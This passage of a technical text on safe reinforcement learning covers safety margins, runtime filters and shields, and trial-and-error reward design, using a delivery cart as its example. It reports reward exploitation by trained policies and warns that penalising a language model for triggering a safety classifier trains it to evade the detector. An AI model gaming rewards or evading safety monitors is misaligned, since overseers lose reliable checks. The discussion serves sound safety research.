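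This figure assumes that contacts per shift follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation that stays at 10. At a mean of 8.6, about a fifth of shifts would then have fewer than zero contacts, which is impossible. If the standard deviation instead stayed at 40% of the mean, as it is when the mean is 25, a mean of about 15 would be enough. The operators would have to measure how much contacts vary between shifts under careful policies before they could choose between targets as far apart as 8.6 and 15.

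*Cantelli's inequality* avoids having to assume a distribution. For any cost $X$ with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance of exceeding the mean by $k$ or more is at most $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+k^2)$. To guarantee that at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of shifts exceed the limit, it is enough that

$$\mu+\sigma\sqrt{\frac1\varepsilon-1}\le d$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the square root is 7, so the mean has to be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit, compared with about 2 for a normal distribution. For $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the square root is 4.4, so a cart that averages 9 contacts would need a standard deviation below about 3.7.

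*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) bases a training method, Canary, on this condition. Counting how often episodes break the limit would be more direct, but with a permitted rate of 2%, only about 2 episodes in 100 would provide any signal. Canary estimates the mean and variance from all the episodes, so its estimates stay fairly stable as the permitted rate shrinks.

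The tests of Canary used three simulated tasks, with 30 training runs each and a permitted violation rate of 2%. A walking robot had to save its battery, a second robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and a third agent had to cross a small frozen lake. The table compares Canary with a method that limits the average cost of the worst 2% of episodes, and with ordinary training that ignores costs. All figures in the table cover the second half of training.

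| Task | Method | Episodes over the limit | Runs within 2% | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
| | Worst-case average | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| | No limit | 69.4% | 0% | 1,321 |
| Hazards | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| | Worst-case average | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| | No limit | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |
| Frozen lake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| | Worst-case average | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |
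| | No limit | 30.8% | 0% | 1.0 |

Canary had the lowest violation rate on every task but earned less reward than the worst-case method. In a further test on the frozen lake, with 500 runs and a range of permitted rates, violations settled at a quarter to a half of the rate that Tangri and Calliess had set. If a team raises the permitted rate to close this gap, an increase worked out on one task could be unsafe on another, because in the main tests the violation rate was a tenth of the permitted rate on the battery task but only slightly below it on the frozen lake.

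On the battery and hazard tasks, Canary never fully met its condition. Typical policies ended 6.1 and 5.0 standard deviations below the limit instead of the required 7. They usually stayed within the real limit anyway, because the condition is much stricter than necessary. A normal distribution would have underestimated the violation rates on these tasks by factors of about 2 million and 30,000.

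If rare bad shifts are the main worry, a runtime limit such as a speed governor might prevent them with less loss of performance than a margin this wide.

### Thresholds that move during training

The threshold can change during training. Zuo and colleagues start with a large margin and reduce it as the algorithm learns more about its environment. Their measure of safety adds up every excess, so safe episodes don't offset unsafe ones. By that standard, a cart that alternates between 15 and 35 contacts is 10 over the limit of 25 half the time, although its average is exactly at the limit.

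Under their assumptions, the total excess stays nearly constant however long training continues. But the reward approaches its best value slowly, because the margin shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the sixth root of the number of episodes. Halving the margin takes about 64 times as many episodes.

Their experiments are small, using randomly generated problems with 20 states, 5 actions and a single constraint, and five runs per method. The decaying margin kept violations near zero, while two other methods repeatedly broke the limit. However, the researchers first multiplied the margin by 0.00001 because the theoretical value was too cautious. The experiments support the general idea of a decaying margin but don't show that the margin in the proof is usable.

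Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, move the threshold in the opposite direction. Their method, D-ATACOM, trains a network to estimate how badly a robot will violate its safety limits in the future, and restricts the robot's actions when a cautious version of that estimate exceeds a threshold. Ideally the threshold would be zero, but the network's estimate is always slightly positive, so zero would rule out almost every action. After each episode, the algorithm compares the actual violation with the amount the designers allow, then lowers the threshold if the violation was over that amount and raises it if it was under.

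They compared this adaptive threshold with several fixed ones on a simulated air hockey robot. Low fixed thresholds limited exploration so much that the network also learned the safety limits more slowly, and the robot took longer to become safe. High ones allowed more violations. The adaptive threshold started high and settled at a lower value that matched the budget.

Whether to start strict or lenient depends mainly on where training takes place. If the cart learns in a real warehouse, every early contact does damage, which favours a wide margin at the start. In a simulator, early contacts are harmless, and a cart that never hits anything may not learn where the shelves are.

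### What a margin costs

Lowering the cart's threshold from 25 contacts to 24 reduces deliveries by only 0.5 per shift, but each further one-contact reduction lowers them by 2. The first part of a margin often sacrifices little performance because the last few contacts allowed below the limit add the fewest deliveries.

Even if the operators don't know this curve, they can bound how much a margin reduces deliveries, using an argument from Zuo and colleagues' proof. They need only one policy that is well within the limit, such as the slow one with 18 contacts and 60 deliveries. It is 7 contacts below the limit, so running it in two-sevenths of the shifts, and the best policy at the limit in the rest, lowers the average to 23 contacts. That mixture makes 68.9 deliveries, so a margin of 2 reduces deliveries by at most about 3.6 if training finds the best policy. The actual reduction in the table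 is 2.5. The bound gets looser as the safe policy gets closer to the limit. If the most careful policy available made 22 contacts, it would have to run in two-thirds of the shifts.

A margin that no policy can meet does much more harm. With a target of 10 contacts, the slow policy would still be 8 over, and the multiplier would rise every round until deliveries hardly counted. Günster and colleagues had a similar problem when they set the budget too low on a task where a cart has to carry an upright pole to a target. With budgets of 0.1 and 5, D-ATACOM learned to balance the pole at the starting point and never moved towards the target. They used a budget of 40 in their main comparison. A method with a multiplier coped better with low budgets because it gave violations more weight without strictly forbidding them. Günster and colleagues note that D-ATACOM's stricter behaviour may still be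 preferable where safety matters more than finishing the task.

The operators also have to weigh the deliveries lost to a margin against the time lost if the policy fails its evaluation. If failing means another month of training, it is worth giving up 2.5 deliveries per shift to raise the chance of passing from 50% to 98%. If they can retrain in an afternoon, they could start with the threshold at 24 and tighten it only if the policy fails. They should then evaluate the new policy on fresh shifts.

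## Enforcing limits at evaluation and in use

A cart trained to stay under 23 contacts can still drive into a shelf at full speed, because the limit only influenced what it learned. A runtime limit, such as a governor that caps the cart at 1.5 metres per second, holds even when the network outputs 3. The operators still have to decide whether to switch the governor on during training, which affects how well the cart works with it and what the cart would do without it.

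### Masks, shields, filters and cut-offs

An *action mask* removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. If the network gives each action a probability, the mask sets the probabilities of forbidden actions to zero and rescales the rest. A filter replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one after the policy has chosen, as the governor does. Similarly, in language models, an output filter can replace a harmful answer with a refusal, and a token cut-off ends generation at a fixed length, even if the answer is unfinished.

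A simple rule may act too late. For example, a fast cart one metre from a shelf will hit it however hard it brakes. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) plan ahead, using a safety rule written in formal logic and a simplified model of what the environment can do, both supplied by the designers. An algorithm treats the problem as a game against an environment that always makes the worst possible move. The resulting *shield* allows only actions after which the system can still avoid breaking the rule, whatever the environment does next.

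One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Once the valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres can flow in each second. The shield therefore stops the valve from being opened when the tank holds more than 93 litres. This guarantee depends on the model being accurate. If 3 litres a second could flow in, the tank might still overflow.

Shields have also been hard to build in practice. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes TEMPEST as, to its authors' knowledge, the only available tool for building shields for environments with random outcomes. The paper connects TEMPEST to Gymnasium, a programming interface that many reinforcement learning packages use.

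### Adding the limit after training

The easiest procedure is to train without the limit and add it afterwards. The policy then learns the behaviour that works best without the limit. A language model that usually reaches its answer after 9,000 tokens will fail most questions under a cut-off of 8,000, even if its reasoning is sound. In robots, the mismatch often appears as *chattering*, a jerky motion that occurs when the policy keeps pushing against the limit and the filter that enforces it keeps correcting the policy.

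*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) tested this procedure on simulated tutoring systems rewarded for keeping students engaged. The smallest example has two actions. An exploit earns 1 point and teaches nothing, while a lesson earns 0.6 points and teaches a concept. The paper compared unconstrained training, the same training with a filter added at evaluation, and its own method, MC-CPO, which uses a multiplier to apply a cost limit during training. The table gives averages over ten runs.

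| Method | Return | Policy chooses the exploit | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.999 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Filter at evaluation only | 0.0005 | 99.9% | 0% |
| MC-CPO | 0.600 | 0.04% | 0.07% |

Because the filter was not used in training, the second policy converged on the exploit, as the first did. The filter then removed the violations and nearly all of the return. The return fell this far only because the filter did not replace the exploit with a useful action. The policy chose the lesson about once in a thousand times, which alone would earn about 0.0006 points. A filter that substituted the lesson would have earned 0.6, as much as MC-CPO.

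A longer version has five concepts, each a prerequisite for the next, and episodes of five steps. The exploit still earns 1 point and a lesson 0.6. The unconstrained policy had a return of 4.77, the filtered one 2.94 and MC-CPO 3.54. MC-CPO's entire lead over filtering came from the exploit, which its policy still chose about 30% of the time. With a discount rate of 0.99, five lessons are worth 2.94 points whether or not the student learns anything, so the filtered policy had the highest return possible without the exploit.

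MC-CPO did teach more. Olukola and Rahimi also counted steps that earned reward without any learning, discounted in the same way. The maximum possible count was 4.90. The count was 4.64 for the unconstrained policy, 3.63 for the filtered one and 2.59 for MC-CPO. A new lesson fails only 20% of the time, so the filtered policy must mostly have repeated lessons the student had already mastered. The filter blocked the exploit, but the policy had never learned which lesson to give next.

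In larger tests with neural networks, the filtered and unconstrained policies both had a return of 34.64, compared with 32.73 for MC-CPO. The equal returns are not evidence about filtering, because the evaluation applied the same mask to the unconstrained policy.

### Training with the limit active

If the governor is on during training, the cart can learn how long an aisle really takes at 1.5 metres per second. Writing $\phi(s,a)$ for the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes $a$ in state $s$, the policy trains on the reward and transitions of the executed action:

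$$r_\phi(s,a)=r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big),\qquad P_\phi(s'\mid s,a)=P\big(s'\mid s,\phi(s,a)\big)$$

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that safety filtering need not reduce the long-run return a safe policy can achieve. The ideal filter replaces an action with a safe one only if the action would take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can remain safe forever. The behaviours available with the filter are therefore exactly the safe ones, and the best of them is the best safe policy. The result requires that training start in a safe state and that the environment, the reward and the filter stay the same over time.

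Two filters were tested on a simulated car, with five runs for each of two tasks. One filter simulated whether the car could still come to a safe stop after each proposed action, and it allowed no violations. The other used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred with either of two unfiltered methods. With both filters, final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

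The proof doesn't cover a filter that also blocks safe actions, such as the cart's governor, which slows the cart even in empty aisles where 3 metres per second would be harmless. Training with the governor on finds the best policy under that restriction, but this policy may make fewer deliveries than the best safe policy without the governor.

The main risk of this procedure is that the policy comes to depend on the filter. With the governor on, outputs of 1.5, 3 and 10 metres per second all have the same result, so training does not favour 1.5. A normal evaluation won't reveal this dependence, which becomes visible when the governor breaks or someone turns it off.

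### Which action gets the credit

After the governor corrects an action, the learner has a proposed action and an executed one, but only one result. Suppose taking a blind corner at 1.5 metres per second earns 0.9 points and taking it at 3 earns 0.2. The policy proposes 3, the governor executes 1.5, and the training code records 0.9 points for the proposed speed of 3.

That record is correct for a policy that outputs 3 with the governor on, but badly wrong for a cart that actually drives at 3 metres per second. If the operators later remove the governor, the cart may take the corner at 3 because, in its data, 3 scored as well as 1.5. Raising the cap partway through training causes the same problem in a replay buffer, because the old steps were recorded under the old cap.

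Recording the 0.9 points for the executed speed, 1.5 metres per second, avoids the false entry, but not every algorithm can use such data. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) explains that *off-policy* algorithms can store the executed action because they can learn from another controller's choices. *On-policy* algorithms adjust the probabilities of actions that the current policy sampled, so they have to store the proposed action and treat the filter as part of the environment. Storing only the executed action also leaves the learner with no evidence about 3 metres per second, so its estimate for that speed may stay too high and the policy may keep proposing it.

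Alshiekh and colleagues update the executed action with the reward it earned and give the proposed action either the same reward or a punishment. Neither choice guarantees that the final policy will stop proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

### Charging for corrections

A third procedure keeps the filter on during training and charges the policy for triggering it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues made the charge proportional to the squared size of the correction:

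$$r'=r_\phi(s,a)-\alpha\,\lVert a-\phi(s,a)\rVert^2$$

They trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, a task with a maximum return of 250. The permitted area was slightly smaller than the figure, so the drone couldn't follow the figure exactly without breaking a limit. The table shows results for the same policies with the filter on and off.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps that broke a limit |
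|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for violations | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 0.2% |

The policies trained without a filter scored 12 to 22 points higher with the filter off than with it on, because they could fly outside the limits. The policies trained with a filter and a small penalty did well with the filter on but could hardly fly without it. At α = 10, the drone's return was the same with the filter on or off, although it still broke some limits with the filter off.

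With the filter on, the differences are small compared with the variation between flights, which had a standard deviation of around 15. The filtered runs also started every training episode from a state that the filter had certified as safe, so the filter and the penalty don't account for all of the improvement. Smoothness improved more clearly. The drone's motor commands changed less than half as fast with the filter and α = 1 as with neither filter nor penalty. However, each training step took about five times as long because the filter had to solve an optimization problem.

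On a real drone, where the maximum return was 375, the policy trained with neither filter nor penalty scored 264 when the filter was on. A policy trained with a penalty for violations scored 312, and the best one trained with the filter scored 316. A team that can't run its filter during training may get much of the benefit from an ordinary penalty.

Too large a penalty makes a policy overcautious, as the result for α = 100 suggests. Learning algorithms explore by adding random variation to actions. If the cart's speed varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, a policy that aims for exactly 1.5 will trigger the governor half the time, while one that aims for 1.3 will trigger it about 2% of the time. A large penalty favours aiming for 1.3, and the cart may still drive that slowly after the random variation is removed. In a small grid world with a moving opponent, Alshiekh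 and colleagues also found that the learner discovered the best path only when it could offer the shield three actions in order of preference and was not penalised for corrections.

Penalizing a model for triggering a filter is riskier when the filter is fallible. A governor measures speed directly, so a model can avoid triggering it only by outputting a lower speed. But penalizing a language model for triggering a classifier that blocks harmful text trains it against a detector. Training with the classifier active can have the same effect even without a penalty, if a blocked answer gets a lower reward than one that gets through. In both cases, the team needs a held-out check, like the cart's camera footage.

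### Measuring the cart with the limiter on and off

Suppose the operators train three carts, one by each procedure, and test each with the governor on and off. The reward is 1 point per delivery minus 0.2 per contact, and it favours the fast policy when the governor is off.

| Training | On: deliveries | On: contacts | On: steps corrected | Off: deliveries | Off: contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
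| Governor added afterwards | 61 | 27 | 45% | 80 | 41 |
| Governor active | 70 | 23 | 60% | 76 | 58 |
| Governor active, corrections charged | 69 | 23 | 2% | 70 | 24 |

The cart passes or fails on its result with the governor on, because that is how people will use it. The first cart fails, with 27 contacts. It learned to cross junctions at 3 metres per second, and at half that speed it is still in the junction when other traffic arrives. Testing it only with the governor off would have missed this problem and overstated its deliveries by 19 per shift.

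The other two carts look almost identical with the governor on. With it off, the second makes 58 contacts and the third makes 24. If the governor never fails, the operators should prefer the second cart for its extra delivery. If a worker can switch the governor off to clear a backlog, the third is much better. The operators should run the test without the governor in a simulator or an empty warehouse, since it is meant to show how badly the cart might behave.

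The share of corrected steps is easy to record and gives an early warning. A rate of 60% shows that the cart relies heavily on the governor. A rate of 2% is less informative for the third cart, because training pushed that number down. It could mean that the cart drives sensibly everywhere, or only that it keeps its speed just under 1.5. The test with the governor off helps distinguish these cases.

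### Letting evaluators set the threshold

A governor cannot directly enforce an average of 25 contacts per shift, because it acts on one step at a time. The policy can instead take the threshold $d$ as an input and choose actions from $\pi(a\mid s,d)$. The operators could then set $d$ to 25 for an ordinary shift and 15 for one with many visitors, without retraining.

*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trained such policies with data collected at just three thresholds, 20, 40 and 60. The method first learns to estimate reward and cost at thresholds it hasn't tried. For each threshold, it then calculates the action probabilities that would yield the most reward while keeping cost within the limit, and trains a single network to reproduce them.

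The policies were tested at 13 thresholds from 10 to 70 on five simulated robot tasks. The average cost above the limit ranged from 0.2 to 3.1, depending on the task. Adding the threshold as an extra input to two standard methods with multipliers gave averages between 2.8 and 23.7, so the input alone isn't enough. On one task, in which a four-legged robot runs between two boundaries, blending policies trained separately at neighbouring thresholds was safer than the new method. The blended policies exceeded the limit by 0.2 on average, compared with 3.1 for the new method, but earned about 5% less reward.

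The threshold input doesn't enforce the limit as a governor would. A cart set to 25 may average 27, so the operators have to test every setting they plan to use. If the excess is consistent, they can compensate by entering 22 or 23. This applies the margin from the previous section without another training run.

### When a penalty is still necessary

A runtime limit can replace a training penalty if it prevents the harm completely, is active during training and will always be active in use. These are roughly the conditions of Oh and colleagues' proof. If the operators' only concern is the cart exceeding 1.5 metres per second, and nobody can disable the governor, a speeding penalty has no benefit and could make the cart overcautious.

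The cart's contacts don't meet these conditions. A cart at 1.5 metres per second can still knock over a stack of boxes, so the reward needs its contact penalty or constraint even with the governor. A penalty also helps when the corrections themselves do some harm. For example, a filter that prevents collisions by braking hard may spill the load, while a policy that slows down earlier would avoid the collision and the spill.

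A team also needs both the limit and the penalty if the limit could fail or be removed. The penalty should then apply to what the policy proposes, as the penalty for corrections does, because the governor prevents a dangerous output from having its usual consequences. From a penalty on contacts alone, the second cart would learn very little about driving at 3 metres per second, since it never drove that fast in training.

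## Revising the reward by trial and error

Even after the operators have chosen a contact penalty, a shaping potential and a governor, their first trained cart will probably disappoint them, so they will change the reward and train again, perhaps dozens of times. Each revision may be sensible, but together the revisions amount to a search for the reward with the best evaluation score. That search can select a reward that scores well because of luck or flaws in the evaluation, much as a learning algorithm exploits flaws in a reward.

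### An optimizer around the optimizer

The design loop has four steps: propose a reward, train a policy on it, evaluate the policy, and revise the reward. Inside the loop, the learning algorithm changes the policy to increase the reward. Around it, the designers change the reward to increase the evaluation score. If $A(R)$ is the policy that training produces from reward $R$, and $F$ is the evaluation score, the designers are looking for

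$$R^*\in\arg\max_R\ \mathbb{E}\big[F(A(R))\big]$$

The expectation averages over randomness in training and differences between environments. $F$ stays fixed throughout the search because replacing the metric raises separate problems. The loop uses $F$ as a selection metric, but revising the reward can pass on more information than choosing between finished runs, because the designers also see what the cart did wrong.

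Singh, Lewis and Barto defined the optimal reward this way in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). Because the formula includes the learning algorithm, the best reward for one learner may not be the best for another, and neither has to equal $F$.

They demonstrated this with a task called Hungry Thirsty. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner, water in another, and walls in between. It stops being hungry for one step each time it eats, but it can't eat while it is thirsty. After it drinks, it becomes thirsty again with a probability of 0.1 per step. The score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry, so drinking helps only by allowing the agent to eat.

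Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The obvious choice, a positive reward for not being hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it wasn't. Some rewards ignored thirst, and every reward that beat the best of these penalized it. A penalty of about 0.04 worked best. With some other rewards, the agent spent much more time not thirsty but rarely ate.

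A perfect learner would not need the thirst penalty, since it could work out the value of water from the score alone. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) tested this idea on a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead. If the worm is further away than that, a reward for eating gives the bird no reason to prefer any direction, so it moves at random. Adding a reward for actions the bird hadn't taken recently made it search systematically. In some cases this helped as much as planning two steps further ahead. The benefit disappeared once the bird could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach any worm.

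In a second version, the bird couldn't see a worm until reaching it. When rewarded only for eating, it ate almost nothing, less than a bird that moved at random. With the best reward, it ate 0.075 worms per step, about two-thirds as many as an agent that remembered where it had already looked.

Extra terms in the cart's reward may therefore be a legitimate way to help a limited learner, and the operators may need to drop or retune them when they change the learning algorithm.

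### Does a tuned reward still work with another learner?

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) tested how well rewards carry over to different learning settings. They used a version of Hungry Thirsty with 200-step episodes and tried 5,196 rewards, again with one number for each combination of hunger and thirst. They trained ten agents on each reward with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, then repeated the experiment with different discount rates and learning rates (the size of each learning update). Each time, they ranked the rewards by how many steps the agents spent not hungry during training.

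They compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of items, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and around 0 if they are unrelated. Tau ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 between discount rates of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and was 0.11 between two learning rates. Ignoring ties, two settings therefore put a pair of rewards in the same order only 52% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

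Some of this disagreement must be noise, because an average over ten agents can't reliably order thousands of similar rewards. But the largest differences were real. In 1,000 further runs, agents given one reward averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger, out of a possible 400,000, at a discount rate of 0.8, but only about 13,000 at 0.99.

Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. Booth and colleagues compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on 107 rewards written by people. Tau was 0.25 between PPO and A2C, and ranged from −0.08 to 0.13 for the other pairs. One reward scored about 232,000 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, it averaged about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C. The gap had shrunk by almost half, as one would expect when an example is chosen for its large gap, but it was still large.

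The plain metric, which gives 1 point for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise, was the best of the 107 rewards for two of the four algorithms, PPO and A2C. A team that never tries the plain metric won't find out whether it works better than the rewards they designed.

Even for Q-learning at a discount rate of 0.99, the best of the 5,196 rewards gave 0.5 for not being hungry and −0.05 for being hungry, whether or not the agent was thirsty. This is the plain metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. In episodes of fixed length, it ranks policies as the metric does, so any advantage it had must have come from helping the agent learn. Singh and colleagues suspected that their simplest rewards failed because they lacked negative values to encourage the agent to try something else.

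Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once as a statement of the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. The cart's operators would write down "deliveries, with at most 25 contacts" and keep that definition fixed, while tuning the training reward as freely as the learning rate. If they compared two algorithms, they would tune the training reward for each and judge both by the fixed definition. Otherwise the comparison would favour whichever algorithm they had used while designing the reward.

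### What experts do in an hour

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people an hour to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could. All had experience or training in reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and those whose agents finished in the top ten received a bonus. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. All the available algorithms could learn from the plain metric, but 97% of participants added shaping.

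Sixteen of the 30 final rewards (53%) failed to encode the task. A perfect learner trained on one of them would have scored below the optimum for at least one placement of the food and water. Most of the failures appeared only in the harder layouts. 83% of the rewards were valid when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid when they were in opposite corners.

The most common cause was judging each state separately. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and the other two states lie in between. The resulting reward gave 0.3 for every step spent hungry but not thirsty. An agent could collect that indefinitely by staying at the water and drinking, whereas a trip to the food risked a run of −1 rewards on the way back, so its best policy was never to eat. 83% of participants reasoned about states this way, and only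 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

Booth and colleagues tested for overfitting by retraining agents on every reward each participant had tried, using standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. They counted a final reward as overfit if one of the same person's other rewards beat it by more than 20,000 steps with at least one algorithm. This happened to 15 (68%) of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in at least the easy layouts. One of them abandoned a reward that scored 138,000 with DDQN for one that scored 1,000.

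The 68% probably overestimates overfitting. A gap of 20,000 over 5,000 episodes is only four steps per episode, and each final reward had several chances to do worse than an earlier one. The test also didn't check whether the final reward was better with the participant's own algorithm, so some of these participants may have just chosen badly. The 53% is more reliable because it comes from solving the task almost exactly and doesn't depend on luck in training.

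Hungry Thirsty is only one small task, but designing rewards by trial and error is common. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* surveyed research on self-driving cars, and eight research groups described how they had designed their rewards. All eight had started with a weighted sum and kept adjusting the weights or terms until the car drove acceptably. The survey adds that designers probably train the final policy for longer than the trial ones, so they may have tuned the reward for a shorter training run than the final one.

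According to the survey, trial and error is appropriate in two situations. One is designing shaping terms, which help solve the problem rather than define it. The other is when designers learn something about what they want by watching a policy, provided that they change the reward only to reflect what they learned. For example, the cart's operators may notice that a fast cart frightens people and decide that this matters.

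### Letting a language model revise the reward

Designers have used language models to automate this loop since the models became good at programming. In Eureka, published by Ma and colleagues in 2024, a language model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code and writes a batch of reward programs. The system trains a policy on each and keeps the reward whose policy scores best. It then shows the model how the value of each part of that reward changed during training, and the model writes the next batch.

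*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reimplemented 14 published methods in a common framework called BIRD, so that researchers can change one part of a method at a time. In one round of Eureka, eight rewards for teaching a robot arm to press a button produced policies that succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time. Eureka kept the best reward and revised it. A typical search in BIRD tries eight rewards in each of five rounds, so it trains 40 policies.

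The paper then tested 30 design choices, some from earlier methods and some new, on nine simulated robot tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward, instead of the last one
- giving the language model a summary of the results
- scoring candidates by task success
- showing the model the last four turns of its conversation

With 95% confidence intervals, about one useless choice in 40 would look clearly helpful by luck, which is an average of 0.75 among 30 useless choices. Most of the four choices that looked clearly helpful probably do help, though one might not.

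More rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because the revisions mostly adjusted weights. The extra rounds also didn't bring the rewards closer to the reference reward supplied with each benchmark. The paper measured this distance for 40 combinations of method and task. From the first round to the last, it fell significantly in one combination and rose in ten. A reward's distance from the reference was also almost unrelated to how well its policy scored, which fits Singh and colleagues' argument that a useful reward need not resemble the metric.

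One of the best methods, ERA-U, does not use the benchmark score during its search. A model that can interpret images rates how well each policy completed the task, based on 20 frames of its behaviour, and the search keeps the reward with the highest rating. Across 21 tasks, ERA-U beat most of the methods that use the benchmark score directly. The paper ranks one of them, REvolve, below ERA-U in one passage and above it in another. ERA-S, the same method with the benchmark's own signal in place of the ratings, came first.

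So a team can hold a metric out of the search and still do well on it, at least if someone can judge success by eye. But the model's image-based ratings become less useful as the policies improve. On high-scoring policies, they differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly twice the difference for human raters.

High scores also didn't guarantee sensible behaviour. Two of the researchers rated video clips without knowing which method had produced them. On tasks where a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of the 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Two handwritten scripts earned similar rewards by hopping backwards and by rocking in place, which confirmed that high scores on the benchmark don't require natural movement. These results don't show that better scores make movement worse, because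 the raters gave almost every humanoid clip the lowest mark for naturalness. On another task, a robot that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

### How much the winner's score overstates

Suppose the cart's operators try 24 equally good rewards and measure each resulting policy's deliveries per shift with a standard error of 2. The scores differ only by luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest score is on average 3.9 deliveries above the true value, and this overstatement depends on the number of rewards tried as follows.

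| Designs tried | Expected overstatement, in standard errors | With a standard error of 2 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 24 | 1.95 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

The overstatement grows slowly with the number of designs but in direct proportion to the standard error. Four times as many evaluation shifts would halve the standard error and therefore the overstatement, a larger reduction than the operators would get by cutting the search from 24 designs to 5.

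Real designs do differ in true value, so choosing the highest score helps. If the true values have a standard deviation of 2 deliveries, the same as the error, the highest-scoring of 24 designs scores 5.5 deliveries above the average design, but its true value is only about 2.8 above average, so about half of the apparent improvement is real.

A pass mark makes the problem worse. A policy that truly averages 26 contacts, measured with a standard error of 1, has a 16% chance of scoring below 25. If the operators try 24 such designs, the chance that at least one passes is 98%. The margin calculated earlier is enough for a single attempt but can be too small for a long search.

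The same arithmetic applies to the design of ERA-U, because its designers saw the benchmark score even though its search didn't use it. They tried 24 configurations on four tasks and stopped when one beat RDA, the method they started from, by 0.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.11 to 0.32. That interval implies a standard error of about 0.05. If all 24 configurations had been no better than RDA, the best would still have looked about 0.1 better. So luck could account for a good part of the 0.21, though probably not all of it.

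### Fresh seeds and fresh tasks

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on shifts that played no part in the search. In a simulator, this means new random seeds, the numbers that determine the order of deliveries, the movement of people and other chance events. The new score isn't biased in the winner's favour, so the operators should report it alone and not average it with the old one. If they revise the reward again because of the new score, they will need new seeds for the next final test.

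They can still use the same seeds for every design during the search, because differences between carts are easier to see when every cart faces the same busy shifts. The reward may gradually come to suit those particular shifts, which is another reason to use different shifts at the end.

New evaluation seeds don't remove luck in training. Two carts trained on the same reward can turn out differently, so the operators learn little about one by testing the other for 1,000 shifts. If they only want to use the cart they tested, this doesn't matter. If they want to reuse the reward in another warehouse, or claim that it is better than another reward, they should train several carts on it.

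Testing on fresh seeds also won't reveal that a reward works only in one kind of environment. A participant in Booth and colleagues' study wrote a reward that was valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but when they were furthest apart, the best policy under it was to stay hungry. More tests with adjacent corners would not have shown this. ERA-U's designers therefore recalculated their ranking without the four tasks they had used for development, and then without all seven they had used at any stage. ERA-S and ERA-U remained first and second, which is better evidence than the 0.21.

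Designers can also look for the environments most likely to cause trouble. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, treat a reward as evidence about what the designer wants, reliable only in the environments the designer had in mind. Their algorithm keeps track of the possible true rewards that would explain the designer's choice. It then proposes a new environment where the designer's next reward would rule out as many of these as possible. The proposed environments tend to be edge cases where the current reward fails. In a simulated task where a car had to merge into another lane, the method improved driving in held-out environments more quickly. For the cart, it might propose an aisle with a person at one end and a dead end at the other. The operators could then check whether the reward makes the cart wait, before a real cart enters such an aisle.

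### Holdouts for repeated use

New tests are easy to create in a simulator, but they are expensive when each one needs a real warehouse, or human graders for a language model's answers. Two methods from 2015 help a fixed test stay reliable for longer by limiting what designers learn from it.

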